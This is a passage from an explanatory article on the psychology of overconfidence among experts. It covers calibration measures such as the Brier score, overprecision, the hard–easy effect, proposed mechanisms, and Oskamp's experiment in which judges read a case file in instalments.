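# Expertise and overconfidence: when long study raises confidence faster than accuracy

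## What calibration, overconfidence and expertise mean

Overconfidence means being surer of one's judgments than one's record of being right justifies. Psychologists measure it by asking people questions, asking how sure they are of each answer, and then checking the answers. Economists and medical researchers do much the same with forecasts and diagnoses. People who study a case or a field for a long time usually become surer of their judgments about it, often with good reason, because they have learned something. But study might raise their confidence more than their accuracy, in which case they would know more and still be more overconfident than before.

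A person can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. In an invented example, a novice answers a set of questions with 50% confidence on average and gets 45% right. Years later, as a specialist, the same person answers similar questions with 85% confidence and gets 65% right. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, so the specialist is the better person to ask. But confidence has risen by 35 points, so overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, has grown from 5 points to 20. Critics who call experts overconfident and defenders who point to their superior accuracy may therefore both be right.

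### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of all the claims they hold at 80%, about 80% should be true. As Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips explain in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), an early review of the subject, a single wrong answer proves nothing about calibration, because statements held at 70% should turn out false three times in ten. But if someone gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 are true, that person is poorly calibrated. To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, group them by stated confidence, and compare the confidence in each group with the share of right answers.

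Many studies summarize calibration with one figure, the confidence–accuracy gap, which is average stated confidence minus the percentage correct. A positive gap means overconfidence. The figure is convenient but crude, because someone who is too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others can have a gap of zero.

A person can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give higher confidence to answers that prove right than to those that prove wrong.

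The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying "50%" every time scores 0.25. (Some researchers add the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles every figure.) Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they believe it is *p* but say *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

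Take a forecaster who makes 100 forecasts, half at 90% and half at 60%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share true | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.24 |
| All (mean 75%) | 100 | 65 | 65% | 0.245 |

Mean confidence is 75% and accuracy is 65%. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the forecasts made at 90% confidence. Those forecasts score 0.25, the same as if the forecaster had said "50%" each time.

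Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and Lichtenstein and colleagues set out the version that applies here:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

0.245 = 0.2275 − 0.0025 + 0.02

Uncertainty is the share of forecasts that came true times the share that did not, here 0.65 × 0.35. It is also the score of someone who knows only the overall rate and says "65%" every time. For forecasts of fixed events, such as rain, it measures how unpredictable the events were. In quizzes where people choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it, it depends on how often they choose correctly, so Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling it "knowledge".

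Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share of true forecasts and the overall share. Here the forecasts made at 90% came true 70% of the time, and those made at 60% came true 60% of the time. Each share is 5 points from the overall 65%, so resolution is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is very low. The forecaster gave the two groups probabilities 30 points apart, but the shares that came true were only 10 points apart. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's share of true forecasts and its stated probability. The forecasts at 60% add nothing to it. Those at 90% are off by 20 points, which gives 0.2², or 0.04, and they make up half the total, so they add 0.02.

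So miscalibration worsens this forecaster's score by eight times as much as resolution improves it, and saying "65%" every time would have scored better. A client who knows the forecaster's record can read every "90%" as "70%", which lowers the score to 0.225, better than using the overall rate alone. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, note that statistical adjustment can correct calibration after the fact but cannot add missing resolution. An overconfident expert who can tell strong cases from weak ones is therefore still useful if someone has recorded how the expert's past forecasts turned out.

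Measuring calibration reliably takes a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a simulated judge who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 items, this judge can have as much as a one in two chance of looking perfectly calibrated. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018), the three-way split of the Brier score also requires researchers to round forecasts into groups, and it gives biased estimates of what a larger sample would show.

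### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

The word "overconfidence" covers three different mistakes. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) attribute many of the contradictions in the research to treating the three as one.

Overestimation is thinking that one's performance or ability is better than it is. A student overestimates her score if she believes she got five questions out of ten right when she got three. Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher among others than one does, as when she guesses that she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is right. To detect it, researchers commonly ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a true value, such as the length of the Nile. The share of a person's ranges that contain the true value is the hit rate, which should be 90% for 90% ranges. In the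 studies that Moore and Healy cite, it is below 50%. Soll, Palley and colleagues report hit rates as low as 50% in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. Overprecision persists when people give wider ranges. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked for ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, and found that they missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

The most common way of studying overconfidence cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Researchers ask people a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how likely they are to be right. Someone who gives too high a probability has both overestimated her performance on that item and been too sure of a belief, so the resulting confidence–accuracy gap mixes the two errors. Moore and Healy count roughly three quarters of all overestimation studies as being of this type. Researchers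 can partly separate the errors by asking people afterwards how many items they got right on the whole quiz.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe that others did better; on easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe that they did better than others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Healy can explain this pattern without assuming vanity, because people have poor information about their own scores and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects everyone, including herself, to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it proves very hard and they all get two. She has a rough sense that it went badly, so she lowers her guess about her own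 score to, say, three. She knows less about how the others did, so she lowers her guess about their scores only to four. She has overestimated her score and underplaced herself. A specialist in a difficult field could likewise overrate her own forecasts while underrating her standing among colleagues.

Overprecision is more persistent. Its size depends on how researchers ask the question, but Moore and Healy found no format that reliably produced underprecision instead.

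### The hard–easy effect

Overconfidence tends to be large on hard questions and to shrink or reverse on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. Across 16 of their own experiments with two-answer questions, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident when the questions were harder, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy.

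This complicates comparisons between experts and novices, because the same quiz is easier for experts. Suppose everyone in both groups says "75%" to every question, and the novices are right 55% of the time and the experts 80%. The novices are overconfident by 20 points and the experts underconfident by 5, but both groups have zero resolution, because their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong. A researcher who looked only at the gap between confidence and accuracy might wrongly conclude that expertise teaches people the limits of their knowledge. Real data can show a similar pattern. In Han and Dunning's *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, specialists were less overconfident than other people but had similarly low resolution. The John Templeton Foundation's summary of the work, *The Overconfidence Game*, attributes the smaller gap to specialists getting more answers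 right.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, think psychology explains very little of why people look overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. On two-answer questions the confidence scale runs from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty), so a careless report from someone who is certain can only err downwards, and one from someone who is guessing can only err upwards. This carelessness alone can produce the pattern, and so can luck. Someone whose true accuracy and confidence are both 75% may happen to get easier questions, score 80%, and appear underconfident by 5 points. With harder questions, the same person may score 70% and appear overconfident by 5. Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own samples for these two artefacts. Differences in accuracy accounted for 51% of the variation across samples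 in the gap between confidence and accuracy before the correction, and 6% afterwards. They advise caution about the exact figure because the corrections rest on accumulated assumptions.

Measured overconfidence also depends heavily on how the questions were chosen. In 95 samples where researchers had picked the items or did not say how they had chosen them, people were 73% confident and 64% right. In 35 samples where researchers had drawn the items at random from a defined set, such as all the countries of the world, people were again 73% confident, but 72% right. Quiz writers like surprising facts, which people often get wrong. Difficulty does not explain the whole difference, because among samples where people got 65% right, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for the picked questions and 5 for the random ones.

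Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that almost any judge will show the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so it must tend to fall as accuracy rises whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. In realistic conditions, it nearly always varies less. A perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect, and so does an undergraduate who clicks through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, so researchers can't use the effect to tell how either of them thinks.

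A fair comparison has to hold difficulty constant, and Lichtenstein and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set, and their calibration was no better on their own subject. This is weak evidence against the idea that specialists are especially good at judging what they don't know, though graduate students are hardly experienced experts.

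Given the arithmetic of this effect, we would expect experts who are more accurate than novices to have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. A gap that grows along with accuracy, as in the case of the novice who became a specialist, is more informative because it contradicts that expectation and is much harder to attribute to the test.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers identify experts by years of experience, scores on a knowledge test, or job title or degree. In *Are experts overconfident?*, Sanchez and Dunning (2023) find that the answer depends partly on which of these criteria researchers use.

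Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the usual estimate that reaching the top level in fields such as chess and music takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, though some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000. The estimate comes from people who had already succeeded, so it is better evidence of how long gifted people need than of what practice does for everyone else. Thousands of hours also don't guarantee expertise, because people stop improving if they keep seeing the same easy cases. A doctor who has treated routine complaints for twenty years may have learned little after the first year.

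Choosing experts by a knowledge test ensures that they know more, at least about what was on the test, but they will then usually find the researcher's questions easier, which introduces the hard–easy effect. Titles and degrees are the least reliable signs of skill. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons fluently and consistently about the stars but whose predictions have no connection with events. They reserve "expertise" for knowledge that leads to repeatable superior performance. That is a sensible standard for deciding whom to trust, but it makes accuracy part of the definition. A researcher who wants to know whether a profession's confidence exceeds its skill has to identify experts by title or years of experience and then measure their skill.

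### Three senses of "long study"

"Long study" is also ambiguous. It can mean spending longer on one case, as when a psychologist reads further into a patient's file or an analyst gives another month to the same company. The judge learns more facts about that patient or company, but their general skill stays roughly the same. An obvious way to study this is to give judges the file in instalments and ask for a judgment and a confidence level after each one.

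When many judgments depend on a single case, even a rational person can look miscalibrated. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2020) imagines an urn holding 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin and is about to toss it 100 times. A rational person would be 60% confident that each toss will land heads, but either all the tosses will land heads or none will, so that person is bound to look badly miscalibrated. Forecasts about one company or one government can be linked in the same way. An analyst who misreads a government's intentions may get thirty forecasts wrong because of that one mistake, so the thirty misses are poor evidence about the analyst's calibration in general.

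Training in a field for years differs from studying one case at length because it means seeing many cases and, with luck, finding out how they ended. General skill may well grow with this training, and the relevant comparison is between beginners and veterans, or between the same people early and late in their careers. Someone can have one kind of study without the other, as when a student spends a month on a single patient or a veteran gives each patient ten minutes.

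Specializing means giving up breadth for depth, as when a physician comes to treat only one organ. Larrick and Feiler stress how little skill carries over from one domain to another. After a glance at a chessboard, masters recall the position far better than novices if it comes from a real game, but no better if the pieces are placed at random. Finding out whether confidence is also limited to the specialty requires a test that includes questions from outside it.

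## Theory: why confidence can grow faster than accuracy

A person who gave every new fact its proper weight would, on average, gain confidence only as fast as they gained accuracy. If confidence grows faster, people must be making mistakes in how they count evidence, search for it, draw on memory, or learn from results. Psychologists have proposed a mechanism for each of these, and all four could affect the same expert. Overlapping evidence, one-sided searching and incomplete feedback can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy as study goes on, while the limits of memory would only stop study from closing it.

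### Overlapping evidence

Facts about one case tend to overlap. Someone who knows a student's algebra grade can roughly guess the geometry grade, so learning the geometry grade adds little information. But it feels like confirmation because the two grades usually agree.

In an invented example, a judge predicts how well recruits will do at work from cues, meaning pieces of information such as test scores and interview ratings. Each cue correlates 0.3 with later performance and 0.5 with every other cue. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, and here it runs from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. Its square gives the share of the variation in one that the other explains, so a single cue explains 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in performance. The best use of *n* such cues is to average them, and the share they then explain is:

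*n* × 0.09 / (1 + 0.5(*n* − 1))

The numerator is what the cues would explain if they were uncorrelated with one another. The denominator grows with each added cue, because every cue overlaps with all the others. The share explained never exceeds 0.09/0.5, or 18%, however many cues the judge collects.

| Cues | Variation explained | Variation explained if cues were independent | Right calls | Right calls if cues were independent |
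|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 36% | 62% | 70% |
| 9 | 16.2% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

The last two columns convert these shares into the percentage of recruits whom the judge correctly places above or below average, assuming that all the scores follow a bell curve. Going from one cue to nine raises the judge's accuracy by less than four percentage points, but a judge who treats the cues as independent expects a gain of 26 points. With real recruits, this judge would be even more confident, at about 93% on average, because overlapping cues agree more often than independent ones and so produce more profiles that look clear-cut.

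People do seem to be reassured by such agreement. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argue that people predict the outcome that best resembles the information they have, and are more confident the more that outcome stands out as the best match. They are more confident predicting a B average from two Bs than from an A and a C. The standard statistical model of prediction doesn't support this, because its expected error is the same whether or not the two grades agree. Grades also agree most often when they measure much the same thing, which is when a second grade helps least. With the figures in the example, two cues that correlate 0.5 explain 12% of the variation, while two unrelated cues explain 18%.

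Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' college grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that one pair was highly correlated, the other was not, and all four tests predicted college performance equally well. They swapped the test names for half the participants to rule out an effect of the names. The uncorrelated pair allowed better predictions, but people were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whatever grade they predicted. They were also most confident in extreme predictions, which tend to have the largest errors. Kahneman and Tversky called this high confidence in highly fallible judgments the "illusion of validity".

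The experiment is good evidence that confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but it did not make anyone's file longer. To conclude that long study of a case causes overconfidence, we also have to assume that longer files are more repetitive. That seems likely for a patient's notes or a company's accounts, but an investigator who looked for unrelated sources would avoid the problem. For example, two doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis have good reason to be confident. If the second doctor had read the first one's notes, their agreement would be much weaker evidence, although it might feel just as convincing.

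Kahneman experienced this illusion long before he studied it. In Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, he recalls assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s, using field tests and a personal interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

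Experienced officers on the army's selection board made a related error. After several days of testing, they predicted the final training grades of more than 200 successful candidates, and Kahneman and Tversky compared the predictions with the results. The officers knew of research that put the correlation between such predictions and later performance at only 0.2 to 0.4. At a correlation of 0.3, sensible predictions would have stayed close to the average grade, with about 30% of the spread of the actual grades. Yet apart from predicting too few failures, the officers spread their predictions almost exactly as widely as the actual grades, as if they could predict each candidate's performance accurately.

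In *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), Tversky describes a broader account of confidence, which he and Dale Griffin published in final form in 1992. They distinguish the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its weight, which is how much trust it deserves. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. They think people respond mainly to strength. If so, people should be overconfident when evidence is striking but flimsy, and underconfident when it is modest but solid.

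In one experiment, 50 Stanford students read about a foreign coin that came in two types, one of which landed heads 60% of the time. The students saw the results of 12 spins and said how sure they were about the type. When the other type landed heads 50% of the time, ten heads justified 80% confidence in the first type, and the median answer was 85%. When the other type landed heads only 25% of the time, ten heads justified 99.9% confidence, but the median answer was only 90%. In this second case, seven heads justified 95% confidence, but the median answer was 65%. The students judged how well the results fitted the type they had in mind and paid little attention to how badly the results fitted the other type.

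Meeting someone briefly also produces strong impressions based on little evidence. Tversky and Griffin had students interview each other for five minutes and then predict how they and their partners would play a game where they could cooperate or compete. The students were 84% confident about their own moves and right 81% of the time. They were 83% confident about their partners' moves but right only 68% of the time. Tversky and Griffin also cite a study by David Dunning and colleagues in which people predicted the choices of someone they had just interviewed. They were greatly overconfident when they predicted choices that few people make, even though the researchers had told them how common each choice was. They were slightly underconfident when they predicted common choices. They apparently relied on what they had learned about the individual and neglected what they knew about people in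 general. Anyone who spends months on one case could plausibly make the same mistake.

Overlap between cues can also make evidence more striking without making it more trustworthy, although these experiments did not include overlapping cues. A specialist who reads ten reports that all derive from one informant forms a strong impression from a single source. But extra material can also lower confidence. In research on the dilution effect, people became less sure that a man was a child abuser when they also learned that he managed a hardware store. So we should expect confidence to rise with more material only if the new material fits the story that the person judging already has in mind.

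If this mechanism operates, an expert who studies one case for a long time will early on become nearly as accurate as they will get, then keep gaining confidence. Years of experience in a field need not have the same effect, because each new case has its own outcome, and a specialist who sees enough outcomes may learn which cues give the same information.

### One-sided search for reasons

Also, someone who leans towards an answer and looks mainly for reasons to accept it will find more of them the more they know, whether or not the answer is right.

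Suppose, as another invented example, that each relevant fact multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 1.5. A novice knows two facts for answer A and one for answer B, which make the odds 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, a 60% chance. If the novice overlooks the contrary fact, the odds appear to be 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A specialist knows seven facts for A and five for B, which make A 69% likely. If the specialist overlooks the five contrary facts, the odds appear to be 17 to 1, or 94%. The specialist's extra facts justify 9 points more confidence than the novice's, but the specialist is 25 points more confident. The same mistake therefore makes the novice overconfident by 9 points and the specialist by 25.

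Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether people neglect contrary facts. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. On the first set, people chose an answer and stated their confidence. On the second, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was. They were 72.0% confident and 62.9% right on the first set, a gap of 9.1 points. On the second they were 69.7% confident and 66.9% right, which cut the gap to 2.8 points. Lower confidence and more right answers both narrowed the gap, though the rise in right answers was small enough to be chance.

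Koriat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between people's confidence in their chosen answer and the strength of the first reason they wrote for it. Confidence did not correlate with the strength of the first reason they wrote for the other answer or against the chosen one. People had written down the contrary evidence but didn't use it to decide which of their answers to trust more.

In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one supporting reason, one contradicting reason, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason barely changed the gap between confidence and accuracy, which went from 9.8 points to 9.4, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a contradicting reason reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 5.2, and writing one of each reduced it from 6.7 to 5.7. Only the group that wrote contradicting reasons became reliably better calibrated,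 and even its smaller gap could have been due to chance. Many people found the task hard, and Koriat and colleagues left 11 of them out of the main analysis because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons when asked for contradicting ones. The experiment supports the idea of a one-sided search, but its effects were much weaker than those of the first experiment, which required a thorough survey of the evidence.

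Nobody in these experiments was an expert, so the claim that more knowledge makes the problem worse is an inference. An experiment by Tversky and Chip Heath bears on it more directly. They recruited people who considered themselves experts on football but not politics, or on politics but not football. Each person predicted the results of 20 football games and of the 1988 presidential election in 20 states, and gave a probability for each prediction. The researchers then matched predictions from the two fields to which the same person had given the same probability. Where people's stated confidence averaged about 70%, they were right about 65% of the time in their weak field and only 60% of the time in their strong one.

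Each group's strong field was the other's weak field, so a difference in difficulty between football and politics is unlikely to explain the result. People also preferred betting on their strong field to betting on a lottery with the same stated chance of winning, which cost them about 15% of their expected earnings. However, these were enthusiasts who had declared their own expertise. The comparison also covers only predictions with matching probabilities, so we can't tell from it in which field they were right more often overall. Heath and Tversky didn't ask for reasons, either. Their result fits the idea that knowledge gives people arguments, but it also fits the simpler explanation that feeling competent makes people more confident.

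A one-sided search could affect someone studying a single case as much as a veteran of the field, since both collect material they can use selectively. But training might counteract this, because a good specialist knows the standard objections to a diagnosis or a theory and has seen promising answers fail. If these objections and failures come to mind as readily as the supporting facts, confidence need not grow faster than accuracy. This mechanism implies that the most overconfident experts will be those who know a great deal and rarely have to argue the other side.

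### Small samples from memory

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, propose that when people give a range for an unknown quantity, they recall a handful of similar cases and treat them as a fair picture of what is possible. The account is called the naïve sampling model because, in this account, people accurately report the cases they remember but wrongly assume that a small sample has the same properties as the population it came from.

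In a simplified version, someone estimates a company's revenue by recalling four similar companies and giving the range from the lowest revenue to the highest. The four revenues divide the scale into five slots, with one below the lowest, three between neighbouring revenues, and one above the highest. If the new company comes from the same population, its revenue is equally likely to fall into any of the five. Three of the slots lie inside the range, so the range contains the true revenue 60% of the time. With *n* remembered cases, the probability is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so reaching 90% would take 19 cases.

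The result doesn't depend on how widely the revenues vary, so it applies to specialists as well as novices. Suppose a novice draws on companies of every kind, whose revenues have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $40 million, while a specialist draws on companies of the same size and trade, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If revenues follow a bell curve, the novice's range will be about $82 million wide on average and the specialist's about $21 million. The specialist's answer is far more useful, but both ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. If both people say they are 90% sure, they are equally overconfident, by 30 percentage points. The specialist's better knowledge has narrowed the range without making it more likely to contain the truth, and some comparisons of experts with novices have found much the same thing.

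*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) sets out the full model, in which the range people give depends on how sure they have been asked to be. Someone estimating the population of Burma starts from a fact about it, such as its being in Asia, and recalls a few other Asian countries. If the range is meant to be 100% certain, it stretches from the lowest remembered population to the highest, and the 60% figure applies only to this case. A 90% range stops a little short of both ends and contains the truth less often, about 54% of the time if the populations of Asian countries are evenly spread.

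For a range meant to be 50% certain, people use the middle half of their sample. But small samples usually vary less than the population and are often centred in the wrong place. With four remembered cases from a population that follows a bell curve, the narrow spread alone reduces the hit rate from 50% to 39%, and the misplaced centre reduces it further to 34%. Hansson and colleagues also ran a simulation with the real populations of 188 countries. With three remembered countries, ranges meant to be certain contained the true figure about half the time, as the simple formula implies.

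People should do much better when they use the same memories to judge how likely a given range is to be right. To judge how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, a person can count how many of the remembered countries fall within that range. If one in four does, the answer is 25%. This estimate may be badly wrong in any one case, but it is right on average, whereas the spread of a small sample is too small on average. Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 students. Half of them gave ranges for the populations of countries, and the other half judged how likely those same ranges were to be right. Consistent with the model, the students who produced the ranges were extremely overconfident, and those who judged them were much less so. If experts work the same way, they may give ranges that are far too narrow, yet recognize the problem when someone else proposes an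 identical range.

In 2008 the same three researchers tested whether overconfidence in ranges comes from too little experience or from the limits of short-term memory. In three experiments, people practised a task with feedback. Practice quickly reduced overconfidence when people judged the probability that a given range was right, but even extensive practice made little difference when they produced ranges themselves. People with a larger short-term memory were less overconfident in the ranges they produced, which would be expected if they can hold more cases in mind at once. Juslin, in *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician*, a report on the wider research project, counts this link with memory among the model's successful predictions. However, the link is a correlation, and people with good short-term memories may also differ in reasoning ability or effort.

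In four later experiments, reported in *Naïve Point Estimation*, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin applied the idea to single best guesses. A model based on a few recalled cases fitted people's guesses better than one based on stored summaries. If people kept a running average of everything they had seen, their guesses would become steadier with experience, because the average of 1,000 observations typically misses the true average by about 3% of a standard deviation, compared with about 50% for the average of four. Some participants guessed values that they knew, when asked directly, to be the least likely. This can happen when the true values cluster at two extremes, because a sample of four rarely shows both clusters clearly and people settle on a guess in the empty middle.

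These experiments tested what students do spontaneously, and professionals have other resources. An actuary can look up a table instead of recalling four policyholders. Lindskog and colleagues note that people can change their strategy when they have clear incentives and enough training. The model is most plausible for experts who answer from memory. It implies that years of practice will improve their best guesses and narrow their ranges without bringing their hit rate any closer to 90%, so it can explain why overprecision persists with experience but not why it would increase.

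### Incomplete feedback

People who work in a field for years learn how some of their judgments turned out, which should help correct their errors. In a 1978 article, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people remain very confident in judgments that research has shown to be poor. They focused on judgments that lead to action, such as hiring an applicant or treating a patient, where the decision itself often determines which outcomes a person sees.

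A selector with no skill might accept 500 applicants at random from a pool of 1,000 in which 70 percent would succeed if given the chance.

| Applicants | Would succeed | Would fail | Outcomes the selector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 accepted | 350 | 150 | All |
| 500 rejected | 350 | 150 | None |

The selector sees that 70% of the chosen applicants succeed and takes this as proof of good judgment. The rejected applicants would have succeeded just as often, but the selector never sees that. More experience strengthens the mistaken belief. After ten acceptances, the success rate has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, and a cautious selector might put it down to luck. After 500, the margin is about 4 points, so the selector is justifiably certain of the success rate and wrongly becomes just as certain of their own skill.

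Einhorn and Hogarth modeled how people gain and keep confidence in their own judgment. In their model, confidence depends on experience and on the frequency and importance of successes and failures. They linked the model to people's difficulty in looking for information that might prove them wrong. In the selector example, ten acceptances produce seven successes and three failures, a lead of four, and after 500 acceptances the lead is 200. If confidence follows the lead, it will keep growing while skill stays at zero. Failures might matter more to the selector than successes, but each would have to count more than 2.3 times as much to cancel the lead. This suggests that veterans will be most overconfident in jobs where most cases would have gone well anyway and where failures are easy to forget.

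People may also make up the outcomes they never see. Juslin reports experiments in which people who received no feedback on some judgments filled in the missing results from their own expectations and remembered them. A selector who did this would remember all 500 rejected applicants as people who would have failed. Together with the 350 accepted applicants who succeeded, that makes 850 of the 1,000 decisions seem correct, or 85%. Only 500 were correct, or 50%, because just 150 of the rejected applicants would have failed.

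Even when people receive feedback, they may learn little about their own ability from it. Grossman and Owens (2011), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, gave people a ten-question logic quiz and asked them to estimate either their own score or somebody else's. Each participant then saw the correct score with a random error of up to two points in either direction, and knew about the error. This improved their estimates of that score. Before a second quiz of the same kind, people estimating someone else's score no longer overestimated it, but those estimating their own were nearly as overconfident as they had been before the first. They had learned how they did on one quiz but concluded little about how good they were at such quizzes. One round of feedback is very little compared with a career, but the feedback itself is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, since both received the same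 kind.

Being wrong may not always feel like a mistake, either. In a study reported in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020), people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. They were 66% confident of being within ten pounds but were right 36% of the time. When they were wrong, those who had been surer were more surprised, which should lead people to correct themselves. A second study asked for ranges that people were 50% sure of. When the answer fell outside the range, people's surprise had almost no connection with how wide the range was. Someone who feels no more surprised after missing with a narrow range than with a wide one has little reason to give a wider range next time. This is a possible reason why overprecision persists, but the second study did not show it persisting, because its participants were not overprecise. Their ranges contained the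 truth more than 65% of the time.

The selector's problem applies to experience across many cases, not to long study of one. It should be worst where people see only the results of the options they chose, and mildest where they see how every judgment turned out. Consistent with this, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts commonly give poor probability judgments in fields that lack relevant background data or feedback on outcomes.

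### Self-fulfilling judgments and wicked environments

Following up the rejected applicants would reveal that the selector in the example has no skill, but only if being hired did not itself change an applicant's chance of success. Suppose the company gives everyone it hires a mentor, and this raises their success rate from 70% to 80%. The rejected applicants find similar jobs elsewhere without mentors, and 70% of them succeed. The selector's choices would then do 10 percentage points better than the rest, even though the selector still chose at random. To separate skill from the effect of mentoring, the company would have to hire some of the applicants the selector rejected and give them mentors too.

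Robin Hogarth later called environments "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from their feedback, and "kind" when the feedback is accurate and complete. His best-known example of a wicked environment, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), comes from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. A doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century was renowned for spotting typhoid before the usual symptoms appeared. He believed he could detect it by feeling the tongue, and he went from patient to patient without washing his hands. His predictions repeatedly came true a week or two later because he was spreading the disease himself.

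The doctor got feedback within weeks, when he saw his patients again, and his predictions kept coming true. More feedback of this kind would only have made him surer. Kahneman and Klein conclude that feeling certain of an intuition is no guide to its accuracy, and that one has to ask instead how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a real opportunity to learn its patterns. A colleague could have found the doctor's error by asking him to wash his hands or to make his predictions without touching anyone.

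## Experiments that give a judge more information about one case

When researchers give a judge a case file in instalments, the judge and the case stay the same, so any change in confidence or accuracy comes from the added material or the repeated questioning.

### One life history in four parts

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp published the best-known study of this kind, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, in 1965. He divided one person's life history into four chronological parts and gave them to 32 judges one at a time. After each part, the judges answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp knew the right answers, and said how confident they were. Each question had five choices, so a judge who guessed would get about 20% right.

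| | After the first part | After the fourth part |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 26.0% | 27.8% |
| Average confidence | 33.2% | 52.8% |
| Confidence–accuracy gap | 7.2 points | 25.0 points |

On average, the judges answered about six and a half questions correctly at the start and seven at the end. By then, their confidence implied that they expected to get 13 right.

The judges also changed fewer of their answers at the later stages. They may have formed a picture of the person early on and read the rest of the file in light of it, but a perfectly rational judge would also change fewer answers as the file grew, because each new part would make up a smaller share of the evidence. The problem is that the answers the judges settled on were little better than guesses.

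Only eight of the 32 judges in this study were clinical psychologists, and the others were psychology students, but people often cite it as evidence about experienced clinicians. Richards Heuer calls all 32 psychologists in *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which he wrote for CIA analysts. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, describe them as clinicians diagnosing a patient. More importantly, Oskamp varied how much the judges knew about one person, and everyone's confidence rose as they read a single file. The study did not follow anyone through years of training.

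Oskamp compared the psychologists with the students and found no significant difference, though a group of eight is too small to reveal a moderate difference. He also reported earlier work in which experienced judges were less confident and better calibrated than inexperienced ones. So the paper contains some evidence against the claim people cite it for, that expertise causes overconfidence.

The study's main weakness is that all 25 questions were about the same person, so one misreading could make many answers wrong, as with Dorst's urn of double-sided coins. Suppose that reading a full life history would raise a judge's accuracy to 50% for most people, but this person's later life happened to be misleading. Judges who ended up 50% confident would have been reasonable but still looked badly overconfident. Researchers need to repeat the procedure with many cases to rule this out.

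### Horse races and football games

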